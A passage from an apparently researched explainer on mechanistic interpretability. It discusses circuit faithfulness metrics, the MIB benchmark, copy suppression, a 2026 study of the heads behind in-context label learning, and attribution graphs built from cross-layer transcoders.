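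The 35%, measured on ordinary text, doesn't contradict the earlier evidence from repeated random tokens, where an exact match is the only useful clue.

A wrong hypothesis can also pass. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method can't show which one an activation represents. A hypothesis may also score too well if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers. Redwood suggests letting an opponent make a hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes its score the most, which would expose such omissions.

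Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later said that few others had adopted it, partly because it makes explanations look bad, which he thinks they are.

Variengien, who worked on the Mary-and-John circuit, later tested it with a simple form of causal scrubbing. When he kept the circuit's connections between heads and allowed all MLPs, the model retained 50% of its logit difference. A stricter version that also limited the routes through MLPs retained 22%. The standard deviations across prompts were 57 and 64 percentage points, but with 100 prompts the averages are uncertain by only about 6 points, far less than their distance from 87%. Variengien concluded that the circuit was a worse explanation than he had thought, though still probably one of the best small sets of routes to study.

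### How the ablation changes the score

Some of the difference between 87% and 50% comes from the method. Variengien resampled activations, which does more damage here than replacing them with means. He also removed connections between heads, whereas the original test removed whole heads and let the rest interact freely.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) varied such choices systematically. Removing connections instead of heads raised the circuit's score, while resampling generally lowered it. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit, at every position, also lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores below 0% or above 100%. The version closest to the stated hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%. In that test the circuit favoured the right name much more strongly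 than the full model does, so the ablation had removed something that normally weakens this preference.

The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts first, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5, the ratio of the averages is 70%, but the average of the two ratios is 100%. On the real circuit, averaging the ratios gave substantially higher scores. Some prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

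Variation between prompts is a more serious problem than the choice of average. A circuit can match the model on average while scoring too high on some prompts and too low on others. Miller and colleagues found this in the Mary-and-John circuit and, with a different measure, in the circuit for Python documentation strings. Wang and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for their circuit. A table in their appendix lists a logit difference of 2.62 with nothing removed, which would be 74% of the model's, and they don't explain why this differs from the 87% they report elsewhere.

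No single ablation is correct for every purpose, because the ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only token positions. It belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which preserves it because positions are the same in every input. Three automatic search methods that used resampling had failed to recover the supposedly correct circuit, which had been defined by zero ablation. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues redefined it by resampling.

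The Mary-and-John circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Mean ablation supplies the information that the next word should be a name, so a test that uses it doesn't show how the model computes that information.

### A common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, fixes these choices so that researchers can compare search methods. It covers the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. It uses only combinations of model and task on which the model is at least 75% accurate. Everything outside a proposed circuit receives its activation from a matched prompt with a different answer. Faithfulness is

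$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. MIB then combines the results in two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so zero is best.

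Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published the standings in November 2025, after a competition with three teams in this part of the benchmark. The leaderboard has remained open since. These are results for the three combinations that most of the entries covered:

| Method | GPT-2, names: CMD / CPR | Qwen-2.5, names: CMD / CPR | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice: CMD / CPR |
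|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| With gradients averaged over input changes | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| With gradients averaged over activation changes | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Selection of stable connections | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

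The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from the first three methods and a fourth that learns which connections to remove. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) introduces the ensemble and reports that it performed best overall on both measures. The ensemble had the highest CPR on all three combinations, including one tie, but the lowest CMD on only one. The last method in the table discards connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data. It did well on most of the tasks it entered, but its CMD on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

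Compared with a random circuit's CMD of about 0.7, the best methods' scores on the names task leave almost no room for improvement. The methods still differ on the harder science questions, where the three baselines in the table ranged from 0.18 to 0.37 in Llama-3.1. Later work also uses the benchmark. For example, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of the gradient-based methods.

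Different circuits score best on the two measures. A series of circuits with a CMD of 0.03 must have a CPR between 0.97 and 1.03, so the CPR of 2.43 in the table and the CMD beside it must come from different circuits. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favour the right answer more than twice as strongly as the model does, averaged over sizes. Leaving out components like the negative name movers is one way to get such a high CPR. CMD is therefore the better measure for explaining a model.

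Neither score shows that a circuit is the right one. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established method gives a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so it uses artificial transformers. It compiles a known program into one transformer, then trains a second to perform the same computation with more natural weights. Only 8 of 30 candidates reproduced the program well enough to be used.

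### One head across all text

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to explain everything that one head does, rather than how many heads perform one task. They studied a negative name mover, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), on OpenWebText, a reproduction of the model's training data.

They found that the head reduces mistaken copying. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which already appears in the text. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This also explains its role in the Mary-and-John task, where it lowers the logit for "Mary" after the name movers have predicted it, even though that prediction is right.

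Tests of both the OV and QK circuits support this account. McDougall and colleagues represented each token by the output of the first MLP layer. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the token's logit was among the ten that fell most when the head attended to it. To test where the head attends, they built a query for each token from its unembedding vector, which represents a prediction of that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the query best matched the key of the same token.

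They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as the most likely next words, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token. They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

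$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average divergence with only copy suppression kept}}{\text{average divergence with the head mean-ablated}}$$

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only where it attends gave 95.2%, so most of the unexplained effect lies in what it writes. For the 1% of predictions that ablating the head changed most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect.

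This test is demanding because it covers ordinary text instead of 15 templates, but the 76.9% measures only the head's direct effect, though that accounted for most of its influence on the loss. The restriction on attention also used the model's actual predictions instead of the QK circuit, and a version that restricted the queries themselves recovered less. McDougall and colleagues don't explain when the head suppresses a copy or how strongly.

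### What the word "circuit" implies

If a head in the Mary-and-John circuit performs copy suppression in all kinds of text, it is not specific to that circuit's task. Wang and colleagues saw signs that other heads in the circuit are not specific to the task either, since most of the name movers and backup heads also helped to continue repeated sequences of random tokens.

One objection to the word "circuit" is that it combines claims of sparsity, localisability and modularity. Sparsity means that a few components are enough. Localisability means that the behaviour depends on those components and not on others. Modularity means that they form a separate unit for that behaviour, as a circuit in an electronic device might. Faithfulness and minimality bear on sparsity and localisability, and completeness bears on localisability, but none of these criteria tests modularity.

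Some claims about a circuit can hold while others fail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests modularity by ablating the circuit for one task and measuring the effect on another. Ablating an unrelated task's circuit damaged performance about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, since ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's. But they were less consistent, because the neurons that recurred across examples of a task made up only a small part of the circuit for each example.

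The choice of unit therefore involves a trade-off. Large components may recur from prompt to prompt because many tasks use them, while neurons can be specific to a task without forming one fixed circuit for it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studies a model whose neurons are more interpretable and finds a circuit of only 11 neurons that retains 95% of the probability of a chosen answer. Without those neurons, the rest of the model still retains 20%, so the behaviour is not entirely confined to the circuit. (The paper calls the 20% figure completeness, but Wang and colleagues use the word differently.) The paper presents the circuit as a single qualitative example, so it can't show whether the same neurons serve other tasks.

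A lack of modularity matters more for some purposes than others. A circuit can still explain how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" even if its components also serve other tasks. But someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability by ablating its circuit needs to know what else those components do, and faithfulness scores don't measure that.

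## A 2026 case: how models learn labels from examples in the prompt

Researchers test a circuit more rigorously when they say in advance what it should do under new conditions. Gao and Gao did this in November 2026 for several of their experiments on in-context learning, and they report the failed predictions as well as the successful ones.

Gao and Gao's prompts list short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label. Sentences about food might have the label "foo", and praise for films and books the label "bar". The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow. If the new sentence is "The steak rested before it was sliced", the right answer is "foo". The labels are arbitrary, so the model can learn what they stand for only from the prompt. Many of the experiments used twelve examples, six for each label. Gao and Gao measured the right label's logit minus the other label's, which they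 call the margin. They worked mainly on Qwen3-4B and repeated many of the experiments on SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

### The proposed circuit

Researchers already suspected that models rely heavily on the label words when learning from examples. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) proposed that these words gather information about the examples in early layers, and later layers then read it. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) described a similar division in Gemma-2 2B, where lower layers build up each example and higher layers combine them. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reported that replacing a model's activations at all the example answers could switch it between some tasks, but replacing them at only one answer could not.

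Gao and Gao assign the steps to particular heads. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers (numbered from 0), the main path is:

1. In the middle layers, "writers" add the class of each sentence to the residual stream at the label that follows it. This position, which they call a slot, then holds both a label and a class.
2. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 write the class of the new sentence at the final arrow.
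3. About 90 "readers", mostly in layers 21 to 29, attend from the final arrow to the slots with the matching class and copy their labels.
4. "Copiers" in the last six layers read what the readers collected and raise the logit of that label.

The readers in this path are induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. A gate signal lets them work only if some label has occurred more than once, and 24 "brakes" lower the logit of the most recent label.

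Gao and Gao patched keys and values separately and found evidence that a slot holds two separate things, the class in its key and the label in its value. When they swapped the labels throughout the prompt, copying the values of eight readers from the swapped prompt changed the margin by −2.16 nats, while copying their keys changed it by +0.56. When they exchanged the sentences and left the labels in place, copying the keys changed the margin by −0.55 nats and copying the values changed it by only +0.10.

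The sentence exchange is the more informative experiment. The label tokens were the same in both prompts, so any difference at their positions came from the sentences. Copying the keys and values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 produced −2.35 nats of the full −2.87-nat effect. This result is not mathematically guaranteed, unlike the exact recovery from patching the swapped labels in every layer.

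The model never learned some classes, however many examples the prompt contained. These include classes defined by digits or by the third letter of a word, which the model doesn't represent linearly at the arrow. Gao and Gao took a class direction from tasks that the model can do and added it by hand to the correct slots and to the final arrow, which raised accuracy from 50% to 71%. Adding it to only the slots or only the arrow had little effect, as expected if the readers compare the two.

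### The gate

Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. It also did well on a label that appeared only once if the other labels in the prompt repeated, which suggested that the model was using a signal about the prompt as a whole. The rise in accuracy alone would not have suggested this, because more examples would help almost any method of learning.

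Gao and Gao found a direction, $g$, in the residual stream at the final arrow that separates prompts with repeated labels (about +18 along $g$) from matched prompts without them (about −21). Sixteen duplicate-token heads in early layers supply part of the signal. Ablating them moved prompts with repeats from +18.3 to −0.3, about half the way to the value for prompts without repeats, and the source of the other half is unknown. In a later experiment, ablating the same heads lowered the value only to +13, so their share is uncertain.

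The gate works partly through the attention sink, a position that absorbs attention a head doesn't use elsewhere. In these prompts, the sink is the first token. Gao and Gao tested this route with the duplicate-token heads ablated throughout. On prompts without repeats, one strong reader put 0.91 of its attention on the sink. Adding $g$ at the arrow reduced this to 0.37 and raised the margin by 0.58 nats. When they removed $g$ from the queries of twenty readers and left it everywhere else, the gain fell to 0.43 nats. With twice as much $g$, the same removal reduced the gain from 0.90 to 0.61 nats. The proposed route therefore accounts for a quarter to a third of the gate's effect, and Gao and Gao could not identify what produces the rest.

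The gate is much weaker in Llama, which still gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.

### A formula for the readers' attention

Suppose a prompt has $N$ slots, of which $n$ match the class of the new sentence. Give every matching slot the attention score $L$ and every other slot the score 0, and let $c$ be the total weight of the sink and all remaining positions before normalisation. The share of a reader's attention that goes to matching slots is then

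$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + c}$$

Gao and Gao write $c$ as two constants, but only their sum affects the result. The following table uses the illustrative values $e^L = 10$ and $c = 14$:

| Examples | Classes | Matching slots | Share from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 30/53 = 0.57 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 20/44 = 0.45 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 10/29 = 0.34 |
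| 18 | 2 | 9 | 90/113 = 0.80 |
| 18 | 6 | 3 | 30/59 = 0.51 |

The values for twelve examples resemble those of the strongest real readers. With two classes, these heads gave the matching slots 0.6–0.8 of their attention, and with six classes the share fell to roughly 0.45.

Gao and Gao fitted the constants of each head on prompts with twelve examples and two, three, four or six classes. The formula matched the measured share to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. This is a weak test, because they fitted two constants to only four numbers for each head. They then used the same constants to predict attention on prompts with one slot per class. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. An error of 0.07 is small for a strong reader but large for the many heads that put only a few hundredths of their attention on the slots.

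Gao and Gao decided in advance that the formula would succeed on prompts with eighteen examples if its median error was below 0.07. The median errors were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the formula overestimated the share of attention on matching slots for more than 90% of heads. For example, one reader head put 0.18 of its attention on matching slots when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine. With constants such as $e^L = 2$ and $c = 49$, the formula gives 0.18 for six slots but 0.24 for nine.

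The measurements also suggest that the formula misdescribes some heads at twelve examples. It implies that the sink's share shrinks as matching slots are added. In the table's example, if the sink made up all of $c$, its share would be 14/44 = 0.32 with two matching slots and 14/80 = 0.18 with six. But in the strongest Qwen readers, the sink's share was 0.34–0.36 at every number of slots and at both prompt lengths. The formula also assumes that all matching slots have the same score, whereas the readers score later slots higher, by 0.5 to 0.85 nats over the length of the prompt. The formula's constants compensate for these errors in the data it was built on, but its predictions fail where the errors change.

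### Who writes the answer

The DLA terms of all components sum to within about 0.05 nats of the model's margin, as they must. On prompts with twelve examples, the average margin was 0.68 nats. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66, those in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. The readers seem unimportant when judged by DLA alone.

Patching indicates that attention in layers 21 to 29 affects the margin mostly through later components. Replacing the new sentence with one of the other class changed the margin by −1.33 nats. The direct contributions of these layers changed by only −0.36, but copying their attention outputs from the altered prompt reproduced −1.10 of that change.

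On another set of prompts, Gao and Gao traced the readers' effect by copying the outputs of twenty readers while holding the inputs of later layers fixed. About a quarter of the effect went through late attention heads, 40% through late MLPs, and the rest directly to the logits. SmolLM3 showed a similar division. In Llama, holding the late layers fixed did not reduce the effect, so the copiers don't seem to be necessary to the mechanism there.

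### Why no single head is responsible

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. This limits what a head can write directly to the margin:

$$|\text{DLA}_i| \le \frac{m_i\,\lVert \Delta x\,W_{OV}^i\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}$$

Here $m_i$ is the head's attention to the slots, $\Delta x$ is the difference between the vectors at slots with the two labels, $w$ is the direction of the logit difference, and $\rho$ is the normalisation divisor. In Qwen, no head wrote more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Reversing the class could move a head from +0.2 to −0.2, so a change of 1.3 nats needs at least four. In practice, 14 heads accounted for half of this change and 46 for 80%.

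Removing any single head therefore removes at most 0.2 nats of direct contribution and leaves most of the answer in place. However, this argument covers only the last step. An earlier head could still control many of the heads that write the answer. The two heads that write the class of the new sentence come close to doing this, since patching just these two produced 40% of the effect of changing the sentence. The 0.2 figure was also measured on one model and one task, and the architecture does not impose it as a limit.

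The ablation results are consistent with the overall account. Ablating a single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats, while ablating twenty lowered it by 0.74. Ablating the 24 brakes raised it by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads. In Llama, ablating any single head that Gao and Gao tested changed the margin by at most 0.12. Ablating the 24 heads they ranked as brakes together raised it by 1.90, so a search that tests heads one at a time could easily miss them.

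If the only problem is that each reader writes too little, amplifying a few readers should replace the rest. Gao and Gao doubled the outputs of three strong readers, and the margin rose by 0.40 nats with rare words such as "zorp" as labels and by 0.25 with symbols such as "foo". They then ablated the other seventeen readers in their set of twenty:

| Intervention | Rare words | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
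| Ablate the other seventeen | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Also multiply the three by four | −0.46 | −0.44 |

Amplification recovered about half of the loss for rare words and almost none for symbols. Multiplying by eight made the results worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the seventeen heads carry information that the three lack. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that limited output strength alone forces the model to use so many heads. Another possible explanation is that later layers respond poorly to unusually large outputs. Even without the ablation, multiplying the three heads' outputs by eight pushed the margin below its normal value.

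### Keeping only the named heads

The circuit-only test replaces the output of every head outside the circuit with a reference value, but only at the final arrow. The slots form normally, so the test covers how the model reads them but not how it writes them.

Gao and Gao first tested a circuit of 67 heads by replacing every other head's output with its average on ordinary text. With rare-word labels, the margin fell from 1.13 nats to −0.79. It fell to −0.83 when they kept a random set of 67 heads instead and to −0.82 when they kept none, so the test did not distinguish the circuit from random heads. These averages are far from the heads' outputs on the task, and replacing about a thousand outputs with them gives the late layers an input unlike any they normally receive.

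References from prompts of the same kind, with the same pair of labels, did separate the sets. A search for heads with small individual effects added 12 more to the circuit. A later search on prompts with meaningful words as labels added another 110. These are the margins in nats when the other heads receive their outputs from another matched prompt:

| Heads kept at the final arrow | Rare words | Symbols |
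|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of about 79 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 189 named heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label, but the table gives 59% for rare words and only 49% for symbols. With averages over matched prompts as the reference, the figures are 77% for rare words and 60% for symbols.

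An error in an earlier version of the test shows how much the reference matters. The replacement outputs came from the next prompt in the dataset, which had the same sentences and the same answer pattern under different labels, so a reference that was meant to be uninformative carried information about the answer. The 79 heads exceeded the full model by 0.49 nats on symbols with that reference, but fell short of it by 0.28 nats with the corrected one.

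### What it means to exceed the full model

The 189 heads produced more than twice the full model's margin, while a random set of the same size produced almost none. This is good evidence that the named heads carry the answer, but not that the 189-head circuit explains the model better than the 79-head one. Wang and colleagues judged a circuit by the gap between it and the full model. On rare words, that gap is 0.47 nats for the 79 heads and 1.26 nats for the 189 heads.

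The circuit overshoots because it leaves out heads that work against the answer. The searches tended to miss these heads because they looked mainly for heads whose removal lowers the margin. Removing the heads outside the circuit in layers 20 to 27 from the full model raised the margin on rare words by 0.99 nats, and removing those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.65. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, but it would be more accurate to say that it contains enough heads to produce the answer. A full explanation should also include heads that change the margin by up to a nat, even if they lower it.

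*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between performance and closeness to the model. The 189 heads perform well but match the model poorly. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) had already reported a large overshoot, with a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one type of misleading sentence.

Matched references also have limits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs of the heads inside it. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automatic searches had found for four language-model tasks. Even when the replacement activations came from real prompts, the circuit that did worse on new prompts got the better faithfulness score in 13–24% of pairs, depending on the search method. Restoring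 some of the original inputs reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases, although up to 50 restorations could be tried for each case.

The misrankings are less clear-cut than they sound, because Geng and colleagues also resampled the rest of the network when they measured performance on new prompts, so they compared two scores that both came from altered inputs. Their result still shows that two reasonable measures can disagree about which circuit is better, and such disagreement is likely when the overshoot is large.

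### Building the circuit and growing it

Gao and Gao also implemented their account by setting the weights of a three-layer attention-only transformer by hand. This model followed the attention formula exactly, by construction, and its gate behaved as in Qwen. On prompts with repeated labels, the margin was 0.83 nats. Removing the duplicate detector reduced it to 0.39, and adding the gate signal back restored it to 0.84. This proves that the parts can together produce the behaviour, but not that a trained model would develop them.

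They therefore trained small transformers with four layers and 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. Each "sentence" had three invented words from one class, and the labels changed with every prompt. The models learned the task with margins near 10 nats. The models had slots and only one or two readers, which were enough because single heads in these models write much more strongly. None of the first six models had a gate.

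Gao and Gao reasoned afterwards that nothing in the training had favoured one, since looking up the label always gave the right answer. They tested this with new training data in which the answer was random whenever no label repeated, so looking it up would not help in those cases. Four of five models learned the task, and all four treated the two kinds of prompt differently, with margins of about 9 nats for repeated labels and 2 nats for unrepeated ones.

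The difference in margins was expected, because training on the new data rewarded it. The better evidence for a gate is that a single direction could partly control the margin. Pushing activations along this direction reduced the margin on prompts with repeats from about 9 nats to about 1 in two of the models, far more than a random push did. In two models, one of them also in the first pair, pushing the other way raised the margin on prompts without repeats, from 2.3 to 8.0 nats in one and from 2.0 to 4.0 in the other. The experiment supports the idea that models develop a gate when copying from the prompt is sometimes a mistake. It didn't examine Qwen's training text, so it doesn't show whether Qwen has a gate for the same reason.

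### Meaningful labels and other model sizes

When the labels are real words, such as "animal" and "food", a model can also use their meaning to answer. Gao and Gao separated the two influences by running each prompt with the natural labels and again with the labels swapped. If $R$ is the part of the margin that follows the examples and $P$ the part that follows the meaning, the two margins are $R+P$ and $R-P$. Qwen3-4B had margins of 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so $R$ was about 2.9 and $P$ about 2.5.

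In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the two parts were almost equal (1.07 and 1.10), and exchanging the labels cancelled the effect of the examples. In the 8-billion-parameter model they were 3.90 and 2.85, so the examples had the larger effect, by about a nat. All four sizes that Gao and Gao tested had readers, brakes and a working gate. Larger models therefore seem to require only a different balance between existing components, not a new one, to follow exchanged labels.

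The 189 heads found in the base version of Qwen3-4B also kept most of their role in the version trained to follow instructions, where they alone retained 79% of $R$.

### The predictions that failed

Many of the predictions about the direction of an effect held. The failures mostly concern its size, or how it changes under new conditions:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The attention formula works for eighteen examples | Median errors of 0.15 and 0.13, about twice the limit set in advance |
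| Ablating the seven heads with the largest direct contributions removes 0.3–0.5 nats | It removed 0.16, with an interval that includes zero |
| Fine-tuning on prompts with many examples strengthens the brakes | No stronger than after fine-tuning on few examples; the readers became about three times as important in both cases |
| With word labels, at most ten more heads matter in the last eight layers | 37 did |
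| The brakes' summed effect grows with model size | It fell from 3.76 nats at 4 billion parameters to 3.27 at 8 billion |
| Adding the gate signal once raises the margin at every size | The effect at 4 billion parameters was not distinguishable from zero |
| Doubling the gate signal has a larger effect at every size | No difference at 8 billion parameters |
| The 1.7-billion-parameter model has a negative margin with exchanged labels | +0.14, with an interval that includes zero |
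| The 0.6-billion-parameter model has a margin below 0.3 nats with rare words | 0.62 |
| Instruction training raises $P$ but not $R$ | Both rose by a factor of about 2.5 |

The second failure is the most relevant to DLA. The largest direct contributors were easy to identify, but their contributions did not reliably predict the effect of removing them. Self-repair would make that effect smaller than predicted, as observed, although the interval is wide enough to include the predicted range.

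Gao and Gao limit their account to choosing between two single-token labels after at most twelve short examples. They did not study longer tasks or models with more than 8 billion parameters. They also use a modest standard for replication across models: an intervention must change the margin in the same direction, with an interval that excludes zero, but the size of the change may differ by up to a factor of three. Even by this standard, one step did not fully replicate. Ablating the duplicate-token heads moved the gate signal in the expected direction in all three models but had the expected effect on the answer only in Qwen.

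## Extending the sum through MLP layers

Path expansion works for attention heads because a head is linear once its attention weights are fixed. An MLP neuron, however, applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, and zero otherwise, and two heads each contribute 1 to that input. Together they produce an output of 0.5, but either head alone would produce zero. The algebra does not determine how to divide the 0.5 between them.

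This limits the method severely, because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. If the residual stream has $d$ dimensions, the attention matrices of one layer have $4d^2$ entries and the two MLP matrices have $8d^2$. Elhage and colleagues point out that the remaining third cannot all be understood without the MLPs either, because many heads interact with them.

### What stays exact

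The expansion fails only between a neuron's input and its output. Take a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, and ignore normalisation and biases. With the starting stream $E = TW_E$, the inputs to the neurons are

$$E\,W_{in} + \sum_h A^h E\, W_{OV}^h W_{in}$$

The expansion of the MLP neurons' inputs is the one-layer expansion with $W_{in}$ in place of the unembedding. The table $W_E W_{in}$ shows how strongly the current token excites or inhibits each neuron, and $W_E W_{OV}^h W_{in}$ shows the same for a token that head $h$ attends to.

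On the output side, neurons with activations $y$ add $y\,W_{out}W_U$ to the logits, so each neuron has a fixed effect on every token's logit per unit of activation. In a deep model, the first formula still holds for the first MLP layer if the attention patterns are fixed. The second formula describes the whole effect of the last MLP layer, apart from the final normalisation. Any path between two MLP layers passes through at least one activation function.

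### Why single neurons are poor units

One could still explain a deep model neuron by neuron if each neuron represented one recognisable thing. Elhage and colleagues found most neurons hard to interpret, except for some about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to short phrases with similar meanings. They had reasons to expect more interpretable neurons. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which should favour giving each feature its own neuron, and MLP layers are wider than the residual stream.

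Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, may explain the difficulty. For example, two neurons can represent three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first two features together would also produce the last pattern, but this ambiguity does little harm if they rarely occur together. The first neuron responds to two unrelated features, so its activation alone doesn't show which one is present. Superposition remains a hypothesis about trained models, and Chris Olah's 2023 follow-up note to the framework lists competing theories.

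### Replacing the MLP layers

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers with transcoders, which are easier to interpret. A transcoder is a network trained to produce an MLP layer's output from its input. It has many more units, called features, than the layer has neurons, but a training penalty keeps almost all of them at zero on any one token. Sparse autoencoders also learn features, but they only describe what a vector contains, while a transcoder approximates the layer's nonlinear step from input to output.

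Their cross-layer transcoder allows each feature to write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream vector at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the estimated MLP output are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(x^{\ell}W_{enc}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} a^{\ell'} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}$$

JumpReLU leaves numbers above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ and the true output, plus a penalty on active features.

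The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and its error was 21.7%.

Replacing all the MLP layers at once is a harder test, because errors in early layers affect the inputs of later ones. In the 18-layer model, replacing them all left the most likely next token unchanged in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it excluded the easiest predictions.

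### Building a graph for one prompt

A model that gives a different answer half the time can't explain the original's answer to a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs.
2. Compute the transcoder's features from the recorded stream vectors.
3. At every layer and position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate as a constant error term.
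4. Hold the attention patterns and divisors at their recorded values.

The corrected model matches the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt, by construction. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold of each feature, so the input to feature $t$ is a sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $s$ runs over earlier features, token embeddings and error terms, and $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ if $s$ is a feature and 1 otherwise. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum over all linear paths from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The logits are sums of the same kind. Each term becomes an edge in an attribution graph, which researchers use to trace an answer back to the prompt.

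The error terms have no incoming edges. If an MLP layer writes 2.0 along some direction and the features account for 1.7, the error term supplies the other 0.3. The graph doesn't show where the 0.3 came from or how it would change on another prompt.

To estimate how much this matters, Ameisen and colleagues trace influence backwards from the output, using the absolute sizes of the edges. In the graph for the 18-layer model's completion of "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", 61% of the influence came from the prompt's tokens and 39% from error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from the tokens. These figures are for a single prompt, and some prompts are much worse. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what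 had led to the refusal.

The full graphs can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand, which they acknowledge is subjective.

Grouping is necessary partly because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders reduce the error, but their features were even more specific, which makes it harder to find a mechanism that recurs across prompts.

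### Checking the graph against the original model

An exact match on one prompt doesn't show that the features interact as the original model's parts do. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions.

One case was Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "36+59=". In the graph, one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a final 6, the features for the sum's last digit weakened, while those for its size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95. Adding 9 to itself would explain the final 8, but the same reasoning fails for the other number. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to itself. The graph predicted which path the change would disrupt but not the exact wrong answer.

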